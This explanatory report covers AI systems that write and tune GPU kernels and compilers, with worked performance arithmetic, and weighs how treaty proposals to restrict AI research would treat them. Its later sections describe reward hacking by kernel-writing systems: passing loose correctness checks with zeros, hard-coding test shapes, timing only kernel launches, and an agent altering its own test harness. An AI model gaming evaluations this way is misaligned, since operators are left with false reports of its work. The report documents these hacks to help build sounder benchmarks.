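# AI systems that optimize GPU kernels and compilers, and how limits on AI research would apply to them

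## GPU kernels, compilers and proposals to limit AI research

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. Training an AI model and using it to answer questions both involve running kernels many times. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip and chooses a fast way to carry them out. Compilers generate much of the kernel code in use. In *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a survey of the field, Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue that the cost and throughput of an AI system often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak speed of its hardware.

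For years a small number of specialists wrote the fastest GPU kernels by hand. Language models now write and tune kernels too. Several groups that fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, have proposed to stop or slow its development. One detailed draft would restrict research as well as large training runs, but its drafters mostly had human researchers in mind. A program that makes AI training cheaper may therefore do work that the rules would forbid a person to do, or it may fall outside the rules.

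### One matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, a kernel takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies their entries pair by pair and adds up the results. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the product has about 16.8 million entries, and each needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP), so the whole product takes about 2 × 4,096³, or roughly 137 billion FLOP. No entry of the product depends on any other, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once.

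*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its benchmark for AI-written kernels, calculates the minimum time for this matrix multiplication on the H100, a data-center GPU from Nvidia. The chip's peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip also has to read both input matrices from its main memory and write the product back. Moving these 96 or so megabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. Arithmetic and data transfer can overlap, so the longer time sets the limit, and no kernel that actually does this work on an H100 can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Engineers call this the roofline model.

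The 96-megabyte figure assumes that each number is moved only once, but a naive kernel moves far more data. If it fetches a row and a column from memory for every entry of the product, each entry requires 16 kilobytes of traffic, and the whole product requires about 275 gigabytes. The kernel still performs 137 billion operations and produces the same answer, but moving the data takes 82 milliseconds, about 600 times the hardware limit, and the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. On real chips the slowdown is somewhat smaller because caches catch many of the repeated reads.

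The usual remedy is tiling. The kernel divides the product into square blocks, called tiles. For each tile, it loads the strips of the two input matrices it needs, a piece at a time, into small, fast memory on the chip. With tiles 128 entries wide, the kernel uses each number it loads for 128 entries instead of one. Traffic drops to about 2.1 gigabytes and the transfer time to 0.64 milliseconds, which is still nearly five times too long. To close the gap, a good kernel works on neighboring tiles at the same time, so that they share data through a larger cache, and fetches the next pieces while it does the arithmetic on the current ones. Larger tiles would also help, but the fast memory is small, and on small matrices large tiles leave part of the chip idle. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the chip.

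Fusion combines successive operations in one kernel to reduce the movement of data. After a multiplication, a neural network usually applies a simple function to every entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A separate kernel for that step has to read the 32-megabyte product from main memory and write 32 megabytes back. This takes about 0.02 milliseconds, almost all of it for moving data. Three such steps in a row would add more than 40 percent to the ideal time of the multiplication. A fused kernel applies the functions while each tile is still on the chip and writes only the final result. It also avoids the fixed delay of launching extra kernels, which matters when the operations are short. The Stanford lab found dozens of problems in its own benchmark that ran so briefly that this delay could obscure the difference between a good kernel and a poor one. FlashAttention, a widely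 used fused kernel, handles the step in which a language model assigns weights to the parts of a text based on how they relate to one another, and it never writes the full table of weights to main memory.

### What compilers add, and why kernel engineers are scarce

Most AI developers never deal with tiles. They write a few lines that specify a multiplication followed by a function, and a compiler or a library of ready-made kernels supplies the GPU code. The compiler decides which operations to fuse, how to divide the work and what order to do it in. Some compilers work with an autotuner, which times many settings and keeps the fastest. Halide and TVM, two well-known frameworks of this kind, separate the computation from the schedule for carrying it out, so software can vary the schedule without changing the result.

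An autotuner can only find optimizations within the set of schedules it searches, however long it runs. People have to design that set, along with the permitted moves and the rules of thumb, and Yu and colleagues see this manual work as the basic constraint on the whole approach. Developers have therefore relied on experts for the kernels that matter most, especially matrix multiplication and attention, which take up most of a language model's running time.

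Such an expert needs to know the mathematics well enough to rearrange it safely and the chip well enough to decide where each byte should be at each moment. Few programmers need both. The knowledge also goes out of date. Yu and colleagues point out that kernels are often so specific to one chip design and one workload that they carry over poorly to the next generation of GPUs, and even more poorly to another manufacturer's. Much the same people have to do new work for each new chip, so developers want to automate it. Language models learn a good deal about hardware from code and documentation, and a computer can check an attempted kernel by running and timing it. The survey covers dozens of systems built on this idea, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

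### Training FLOP and FLOP per second

Training FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. Training FLOP is the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a program achieves.

Take a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the size above which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training; they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. It is about a quarter of what they list for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A developer with 1,000 H100s has a peak rate of 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the length of the run depends on utilization:

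- at 40 percent, 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days;
- at 50 percent, 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁷ × 0.50) ≈ 2.0 million seconds, or about 23 days.

Better kernels are one way to get from the first line to the second, and faster communication between chips is another. The developer saves nearly six days on 1,000 chips, or about 140,000 chip-hours. An inspector who counts operations would record 10²⁴ in both cases, as long as the new kernel does the same arithmetic as the old one. A method that needs fewer operations would lower the count.

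The saving still matters to a regime of this kind because faster kernels let the same chips complete more operations in a given time, even though they don't change the operation count of a given run. A developer who still trains for 29 days can now complete 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft agreement limits chips as well as operations, and would forbid clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of that size would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization and about four at 50 percent.

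### Why restrict research at all

Restricting AI research looks more complicated than capping training runs, and it would require governments to tell scientists what they may study. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea," but they support them because AI capability depends on both the number of operations and the quality of the methods. If a treaty limits only the number of operations, developers can keep improving the methods.

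Their main evidence is an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the training FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Such improvement is called algorithmic progress. Under the draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP need neither approval nor monitoring. At a threefold drop per year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The clusters that inspectors have to find would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became a concern.

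The trend might slow under a treaty, since researchers need chips for their experiments and past gains came while their supply was growing. But even if each threefold drop took two years instead of one, the crossing would still come after about eight years, and the proposed halt could last for decades. The proposal also raises the risk of sudden jumps, which could come with little warning. By the same estimates, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, close to two years of ordinary progress. Some approach other than today's deep learning might also need far less computing power, in which case the thresholds would be of little use.

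Such a rule would require governments to keep track of researchers, and the authors concede that a state could abuse the tracking system. They reply that an unrestricted race would put far more power into far fewer hands. That argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon, and much of the disagreement about research bans is about whether that expectation is right.

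Kernels fit this case only partly. The threefold figure measures operations, so a kernel that runs the same operations faster doesn't change it. But such a kernel makes training cheaper and can have much the same effect as a faster chip. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists among the restricted subjects more efficient AI chips and methods that dramatically reduce the computing resources needed.

### The proposals and their standing in December 2026

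The MIRI draft, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would update the thresholds and the list of restricted research. The draft starts from the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. It cites Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as another proposal to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

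Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules. It would also commit the country to seeking international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers the development and deployment of AI systems and contains no separate rule on research into methods. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A British bill also seeks a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent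 AI*.

No international agreement of this kind is in force in December 2026, and no public account of talks between governments shows one under negotiation. In September, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a channel for reporting incidents to each other, in the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Plans for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The name makes the dialogue sound closer to the MIRI draft than it is, because the White House under President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said Xi Jinping agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

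Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no limit on training or research. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement but doesn't describe the guardrails, so it is weak evidence of anything more. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, secure channels between officials come early, well before negotiations on verifiable limits.

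Governments could therefore still change the draft, and its assumption that AI research depends on a small group of skilled people already looks doubtful. Scher and colleagues expect research restrictions to be practical partly because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills for the work. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could come forward. Scher and colleagues recognized that AI might one day automate much of AI development, and wrote that governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, by more invasive means than the draft contains. They hoped AI development would stop before that point. But a kernel engineer can already give a language model a slow program in the evening and find a faster one in the morning, without knowing how the model produced it. If the rules restrict what researchers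 do, it is unclear whether anyone has done research in this case, and who would be responsible for the result.

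## How automated kernel and compiler optimization works

A kernel engineer who wants a faster matrix multiplication writes a version, checks its answers, times it, and keeps it if it is faster than the last one. Automated optimizers follow the same cycle. A generator produces a candidate, code called an evaluation harness scores it by checking its output and measuring its speed, and a selection rule determines which candidates to keep and build on. Both the tuning programs of the 1990s and the AI agents of 2026 work this way.

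The generator has changed most. Early generators could only pick a few numbers, while current ones can rewrite a whole kernel and choose what to try next. The table lists six kinds, starting with the least automated. "Operator" means the person or organization that gives an optimizer its task and runs it.

| Method | What the machine can change | Can the result be a new algorithm? | What people supply |
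|---|---|---|---|
| Autotuner | A few settings, such as tile sizes | No | The kernel and the settings to try |
| Schedule search | The order and grouping of the work | No | The rules for building schedules |
| Superoptimizer or learned compiler rule | A short run of instructions, or one kind of compiler decision | Only a very short one, from a superoptimizer | The original code and a test, or a decision to learn and sample programs |
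| Evolutionary coding agent | Any code the operator marks as editable | Yes | A starting program, a harness and usually some advice |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | The whole kernel, and during training the model itself | Yes | Practice tasks, a harness and a reward |
| Open-ended agent | The code and the agent's own plan of work | Yes | A goal, a harness and often reference material |

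### Settings and schedules

ATLAS, a linear algebra library from the late 1990s, tuned itself during installation by timing matrix multiplication with many block sizes on the user's processor and keeping the fastest. FFTW, a library from the same years for Fourier transforms (which break a signal into frequencies), timed different ways of splitting a large transform into smaller ones. In both cases, people worked out the mathematics, and the software chose among the versions they had allowed for.

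Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels, comes with an autotuner of the same kind. A programmer writes the kernel once, in terms of tiles, and lists the settings to try. Four values for each of three tile dimensions, three sizes of thread group and four depths of prefetching make 4³ × 3 × 4 = 768 combinations. Jaber and Jaber (2026) report in *AutoKernel* that Triton compiles a kernel in one to five seconds, so trying all the combinations takes about an hour at most. The fastest combination is only known to be best for the matrix shape that the autotuner timed. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) complain in *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind white paper, that researchers have to stop and retune whenever the shape changes.

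Schedule search covers far more options. A plain matrix multiplication has three nested loops, each with 4,096 steps in the example from the previous section. A compiler can split each loop into four smaller ones in 455 ways, if the sizes have to divide evenly. That gives about 94 million combinations for the three loops, not counting the choices of loop order and which operations to fuse. Timing them all at a tenth of a second each would take 109 days. Ansor, the automatic scheduler for TVM, therefore times a sample, trains a small model to predict the speed of the rest, and runs only the most promising candidates on the chip. It also builds the loop structures from general rules, whereas the earlier TVM tuner needed a handwritten template for each operation.

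*KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) notes that compilers bound by those rules usually can't make arbitrary changes to the source code or use techniques such as warp specialization, in which different groups of GPU threads do different jobs at the same time. The fastest attention kernels depend on warp specialization. Searching schedules also can't find a method that needs fewer multiplications, because every schedule carries out the same computation.

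### Instruction sequences and learned compiler rules

A superoptimizer takes a short piece of machine code and searches, without a schedule, for a faster sequence of instructions with the same effect. The idea dates from the 1980s, and Novikov and colleagues list several methods tried since: systematic enumeration, genetic search, random sampling and deep reinforcement learning. A superoptimizer can find tricks that nobody programmed into it. But superoptimizers have mostly worked on small fragments, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length. If each position allows 100 different instructions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of length ten, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

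The more freely a system can generate code, the more it depends on its test harness to catch wrong answers. Nearly all of an autotuner's settings give the right answer, because a person wrote the kernel to work with them. But most random instruction sequences are wrong, and some are wrong only on rare inputs.

Google's MLGO replaces handwritten rules inside a compiler with a small neural network. One such rule determines when to inline a function, which means copying its body into the place where a program calls it. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and can allow the compiler to simplify the code further, but too much of it makes the program bigger. Finding the best combination of choices for a whole program is intractable, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. MLGO's network takes a list of features of each call and outputs whether to inline it. *Magellan*, a conference talk by Chen,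 Novikov and colleagues (2025), reported that Google uses MLGO in Chrome for phones and in its Fuchsia operating system.

The compiler first checks that copying the function is legal, so a bad network can make the program large or slow but can't break it. But engineers have to build a neural network into the compiler and train it, and they can't read the rule it has learned.

### One evolutionary loop, step by step

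A language model can suggest a change anywhere in a program, and its suggestions are far more likely to work than random edits. The AI CUDA Engineer, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is an evolutionary coding agent that uses such suggestions. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) described the first version, and *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) described a revised one. The first version's headline speedups did not hold up, because some kernels exploited gaps in the evaluation harness, but its design is typical of the field.

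The system takes an operation written in PyTorch, the most common software library for neural networks, and produces a kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs.

1. **Translate.** A language model turns the PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel. The harness compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If something fails, another model call summarizes the error message and the first model tries again.
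2. **Sample.** The system writes a prompt with up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the model can pick up which changes helped. It collects proposals from several language models; the first version used o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. High-level tips, such as a different block size, keep the proposals from all looking alike.
3. **Filter.** Compiling and testing a kernel takes a minute or more, so the revised version has language models read the proposals first. One looks for compilation errors, one for faulty memory access and one for numerical mistakes. The proposals with the most votes go on.
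4. **Compile and time.** The harness runs these kernels on an H100, checks their output and measures their speed. Profilers, which are tools that record where a program spends its time, add detail.
5. **Archive.** The system stores each kernel with its results.
6. **Reuse.** The best correct kernels in the archive become the examples in the next round of prompts.

The searches are small. The February version ran ten generations of four kernels each, so it tried 40 kernels per operation. The September version samples eight proposals per generation and sends four to the GPU. According to Sakana, the search took about $5 in model fees per kernel, plus less than two hours on four GPUs.

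Feedback on errors substantially improves the translation step. With ten independent attempts per task, OpenAI's o1-preview translated 63 of 100 basic operations into kernels that passed the check. When it was given the errors from its earlier attempts, it translated 89. The language-model filter is less reliable than running kernels on the GPU, and its three parts correctly classified between 73 and 82 percent of kernels on small test sets. The filter still raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent for the forward pass, in which a network computes its output.

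Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network. The February version didn't cover backward-pass kernels, and the September version found much smaller improvements for them. Lange, Sun and colleagues suspect this is because language models have seen fewer examples of such kernels.

The archive also helps with new operations. The February version searched it for similar code from related tasks and used those kernels as examples, which helped the system translate 6 of 15 operations on which it had previously failed. Most of the optimizations it found would be familiar to a kernel engineer. On ResNet-18, a network for classifying images, it first fused an addition with the function that sets negative numbers to zero, then arranged the threads in two dimensions to match the images, and then moved data into fast on-chip memory.

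### How AlphaEvolve differs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs the same kind of loop, but for any problem that a program can score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reduces it to two parts: a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator that the user normally provides. Sakana built the harness into its system, whereas AlphaEvolve's user writes one for each new problem and marks the blocks of code that the models may edit. The models usually return replacements for specific pieces of that code instead of a whole new program.

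The version in the white paper used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. Each candidate first goes through tests that need little computing, and only those that do well go on to more demanding tests. Because a few thousand samples are enough, the operator can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate.

AlphaEvolve also has a more elaborate memory. A loop that always builds on the fastest programs can get stuck on one design, so AlphaEvolve borrows a method that groups programs by traits and keeps the best of each group. An unusual program can then be kept even if it is slow. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to kernels for computing on encrypted data, gives length and complexity as examples of these traits. AlphaEvolve also evolves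 several populations side by side, another borrowed method. In tests on two mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues got clearly worse results when they switched evolution off and gave the models the same starting program every time.

In Google's best-known use of AlphaEvolve on kernels, the system worked on a matrix multiplication kernel used to train the Gemini models. It could rewrite only the function that picks a tile size for each matrix shape. The arithmetic stayed the same, so the kernel remained correct whatever AlphaEvolve proposed. The engineers collected shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half. The resulting rule also covers new shapes, so it does not need the retuning that an autotuner requires.

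On a mathematical task, the same system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Unlike a new tile size, this is a new algorithm. The same tool can therefore produce either kind of result, depending largely on which code the operator marks as editable and what the harness rewards.

### Rewriting compilers and their output

One way language models can improve compiled code is by editing what the compiler produces. XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks, translates a program through several intermediate forms before it runs on the chip. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit these forms directly for a program built around FlashAttention. Engineers seldom edit such code by hand because compilers have usually optimized it heavily already, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A test harness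 compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The edits directly benefit only that program in one configuration.

The other way is to change the compiler, so that everything it compiles benefits. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new inlining rules for LLVM, a compiler framework used across the software industry. In each round, a language model writes a rule in C++ but leaves its numerical thresholds open. The system rebuilds the compiler with this rule and compiles a large Google program. An autotuner, the simplest method on the list, then tries different thresholds, and the best result goes back to AlphaEvolve as the rule's score. Adding the autotuner reduced the share of invalid candidates to 13 percent, from over 65 percent when the model had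 to write rules and thresholds together.

The search began with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, even without the autotuner, the search had found a rule that made the test program 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's own rule did. Across more than ten other Google programs, Magellan's rule did about as well as MLGO's neural network. Its 143 lines of code can be read by an engineer. LLVM's handwritten version has 2,115 lines, though it serves more purposes.

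Optimizing for speed was harder than optimizing for size, because timings are noisy and each test takes longer. Two searches from scratch, each with a different Gemini model, failed to beat LLVM's rule. A third, in which the newer model started from the older model's best attempt, beat the rule by 0.61 percent. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to another compiler task, the placement of code within a finished program.

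These LLVM experiments concern ordinary software, not AI kernels. Magellan's work on XLA is closer to AI training but more preliminary. In one task, the evolved program determines how to divide a neural network among many chips to limit both computation and communication. After a week it did about as well as the top entries in a public contest, but nobody had yet tested it in the full compiler.

### Training a model to write kernels

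Most evolutionary loops improve the archive without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes kernels for practice tasks, the harness scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kernels become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to train the model, needs tasks paired with good kernels, which are scarce, whereas reinforcement learning can work with only tasks and a harness.

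One difficulty is how to reward the intermediate steps. Kernel writers rarely succeed at the first attempt, and a broken kernel may contain the idea that a later one gets right. Kevin-32B, a version of the open model QwQ-32B, learned from sequences of attempts, and an early attempt got some credit for what came after it. A common way to do this is to add up the later scores at a discount:

R₁ = s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃

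Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores of three attempts, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the first kernel fails and scores 0, the second is correct but slow and scores 0.5, and the third scores 1.5. With γ = 0.5, the first attempt earns 0 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. If only its own score counted, it would earn 0, and training would discourage the step that led to the good kernel.

CUDA-L1 shows the model several earlier kernels and their speeds so that it can compare them before writing the next one. It also uses a language model as a judge, which gives feedback more often than the harness alone would, according to Yu and colleagues. CUDA Agent trains the model in a full development environment, where it can test and profile its code as it works. Dr. Kernel trains models to write Triton kernels and tries to prevent "lazy optimization," in which a model learns to make only trivial changes.

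Jaber and Jaber cite an average speedup of 3.12 times for CUDA-L1 on KernelBench, the Stanford lab's benchmark. They also report that CUDA Agent beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in the benchmark's two easier levels and on 92 percent of tasks in the hardest. Flaws in KernelBench have inflated other systems' speedups. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on a fixed loop do well on single operations but fail on larger combinations of them.

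Reinforcement learning can also take place during a search. The TTT-Discover system, for example, keeps updating its model's weights while it works on a single problem.

### Agents that choose their next step

Agents can now run commands, read documentation and work for hours, so a fixed loop no longer has to direct every step. AutoKernel, from the company RightNow AI, keeps the loop simple. It starts from a complete AI model, profiles it and ranks the kernels by how much the whole model would gain from a faster version. The ranking uses Amdahl's law:

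S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

How much a faster kernel speeds up the whole program depends on the kernel's share of the running time and on how much faster the kernel becomes. If a kernel that takes 60 percent of the time becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole program runs 1.25 times as fast. The same improvement to a kernel that takes 5 percent of the time speeds up the program by less than 2 percent.

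The agent then edits a single file. The harness checks the new kernel on different shapes, number formats and extreme inputs, and runs it three times to check that the outputs match exactly. If the kernel passes and is more than 1 percent faster than the best so far, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it restores the old version. A round takes about 90 seconds, so an overnight run completes 300 to 400 experiments. The system moves to the next kernel after five failures in a row, after two hours, or once the current kernel is twice as fast or reaches 90 percent of the chip's peak. Jaber and Jaber's main speed table covers the starter kernels that come with the system, so it shows little about what the loop adds.

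AVO, from Nvidia, gives the agent more control. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, describe the change with two formulas. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a new candidate comes from

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)),

where P is the collection of earlier programs and their scores. A fixed procedure samples from P, and the language model only does the generating. In AVO this becomes

Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f).

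The agent gets the earlier versions of the kernel, a library of reference material and the scoring function. It decides which versions to study, what to look up, when to run a test and when to drop an idea. A kernel that gives a wrong answer scores zero, and a new version is added to the earlier ones only if its score at least matches the best so far.

Chen, Ye and colleagues ran AVO for seven days on attention kernels for Nvidia's B200 GPU, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. No person intervened during the run, but an automated supervisor did whenever the agent stalled or went in circles. In a separate comparison with equal time on the same hardware, AVO outperformed the best of three earlier evolutionary systems by about 31 percent. This result is direct evidence that the extra freedom helps, though Nvidia's team ran the comparison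 itself.

KernelArc, from the Belgian research center imec, runs several agents at once and gives them different strategies, such as fusion or lower numerical precision. The agents share a short list of what worked and what didn't. After several failures, an agent has to try a different algorithm, programming language or data layout. On an attention-related task with 16 input shapes, a single agent stopped improving at a benchmark score of 0.44, while the group reached 0.55.

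In KernelArc, a separate, deterministic program tests the agents' work and selects what to keep. AutoKernel also separates these tasks from the agent's work. An agent that controlled its own test harness could raise its score by changing the test.

### What people still have to understand

The operator of a modern system doesn't need to know where data should be in memory at each moment, but someone still has to define what counts as success, and that can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions.

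Agents are also given expert knowledge in writing. AutoKernel's agent reads 909 lines of instructions that set out six tiers of optimizations, starting with block sizes. AVO's reference library held Nvidia's programming guides and the source code of FlashAttention-4, one of the two kernels AVO was trying to beat. People who run these systems can reuse such material without mastering it, but these runs don't show what an agent would find if it didn't have the material.

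Oliaro and colleagues tested what a person can still add during a run. They first built an autonomous agent with profiling tools, retrieved documentation and a store of past lessons, and had it write an attention kernel to match FlashAttention-3 without using any of Nvidia's kernel libraries. After 133 steps and about 62 hours of model time, it leveled off at half of FlashAttention-3's speed. They then gave a general-purpose coding agent the same task and harness, and a person asked it short questions when it stalled or claimed to have reached a limit, such as "Is the baseline winning on kernel cycles or only on wallclock?" This agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3.

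Over the project, the agents made about 71 tool calls for each human message. The humans' questions contained no code and no facts about GPUs that the model lacked. By the team's account, every large gain followed a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system or challenged a limit the agent had claimed.

The comparison covers one task, and the weaker agent had less freedom than AVO because a script chose what it should try from sixteen handwritten options. AVO beat expert kernels without any questions. It is also unclear whether a novice would know which claims to doubt. Oliaro and colleagues have since collected 101 general questions for the agent to ask itself, so a person would no longer be needed for this step either. They took 72 from public sources and have not yet tested them.

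## When a measured speedup is real

An automated optimizer keeps the kernel that its evaluation harness scores highest, whatever the reason for the score. The score is usually a speedup, the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's. This ratio rises if the new kernel does the same work faster, but also if it skips some of the work, is compared with a needlessly slow baseline, or finishes after timing has stopped. Reward hacking means getting a high score from an evaluation without doing what its designers wanted to measure.

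A measured speedup is real if it meets four conditions:

- The kernel gives correct output on inputs that played no part in the search.
- The baseline is something a competent engineer would otherwise have used.
- The timing covers all of the work and little else.
- The kernel is no faster than the hardware limit.

### Correct output

GPU arithmetic rounds its results, so two correct kernels that add the same 4,096 products in different orders get slightly different sums. A harness therefore has to accept small errors, which means some incorrect kernels can pass. For example, if it accepts errors of up to 0.01 and all the right answers to a task lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that only writes zeros will pass.

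A kernel can also be correct on the few inputs in the test and wrong on others. The original KernelBench, which most of this research uses, tested each task on inputs of a single shape. A kernel hard-coded for that shape passes even if it fails on every other shape.

Some kernels are wrong by accident. Wafer, a startup that runs kernel-writing agents, describes one that requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory on an AMD chip that offers 65,536. AMD's software at the time ran the kernel anyway, and the kernel read uninitialized memory. The output of such a kernel depends on what was previously in memory, so it may pass one test and fail the next. Wafer added a check that runs the same kernel repeatedly.

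### A fair baseline

PyTorch can run a model one operation at a time or compile it first, and a kernel that beats the uncompiled version can still be slower than the compiled one. In the February 2025 paper on the AI CUDA Engineer, Lange and colleagues list a kernel for layer normalization, a routine rescaling step in neural networks. It is 7.84 times as fast as uncompiled PyTorch but only 0.69 times as fast as compiled PyTorch, so an engineer who already compiles the model would lose time by adopting it.

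A measured speedup can also come from a change in number format. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, but about 495 trillion if it first shortens them to a format called TF32. A kernel that uses TF32 can appear up to seven times as fast as a baseline that doesn't, but the user could get most of that gain by changing one PyTorch setting.

### Honest timing

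The main processor launches a kernel on the GPU without waiting for the result, so a harness has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists synchronization errors among the common hacks it has seen. The generated code does its work in one queue while the harness times another, so the recorded time covers little more than the launch.

Launch time can distort measured speedups even when nobody cheats. One KernelBench task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, originally took 0.013 milliseconds. If the launch accounted for a fixed 0.005 milliseconds of that, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 0.009 milliseconds in total, and the measured speedup would be 1.44 instead of 2. The lab has since enlarged the task until it takes 6.97 milliseconds, so the launch time hardly matters.

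### The hardware limit as a check

By the roofline calculation, an H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit (BF16) numbers, so any shorter measurement is wrong. If the baseline takes 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel can be more than 1.45 times as fast. A claimed tenfold speedup would mean a time of 0.02 milliseconds, about a seventh of the minimum.

The Stanford lab recommends this calculation as a quick way to rule out impossible claims. The lab treats even a time right at the limit as suspicious, because real kernels always lose some time to launches and imperfect use of the chip.

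The limit depends on the method. Strassen's algorithm, from 1969, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, and applying it once would lower the arithmetic time to about 0.121 milliseconds. A result slightly below 0.138 milliseconds could in principle come from a better algorithm, and someone would have to read the code to find out. But no known algorithm comes close to a sevenfold speedup at this size.

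Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A kernel that does only half the required work in 0.15 milliseconds passes, and so does any kernel that beats a bad baseline by a physically possible margin.

### The AI CUDA Engineer: what Sakana claimed

In February 2025, Sakana AI promised kernels as much as 10 to 100 times faster than both plain and compiled PyTorch, according to the announcement quoted in *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025). The company also claimed a speedup of up to five times over existing CUDA kernels, as reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025).

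The accompanying paper reported smaller speedups, at least on average. It covered KernelBench's 250 tasks, each a piece of PyTorch code that a system has to replace with a faster kernel. In the version that Sakana amended after the criticism, Lange and colleagues report success on 186 tasks, meaning that the system produced a kernel at least as fast as plain PyTorch. The median speedup is 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250.

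| Tasks | Median speedup over plain PyTorch | Median speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single operations | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| 100 short sequences of operations | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| 50 whole networks or large parts of them | 1.29 | 0.92 |
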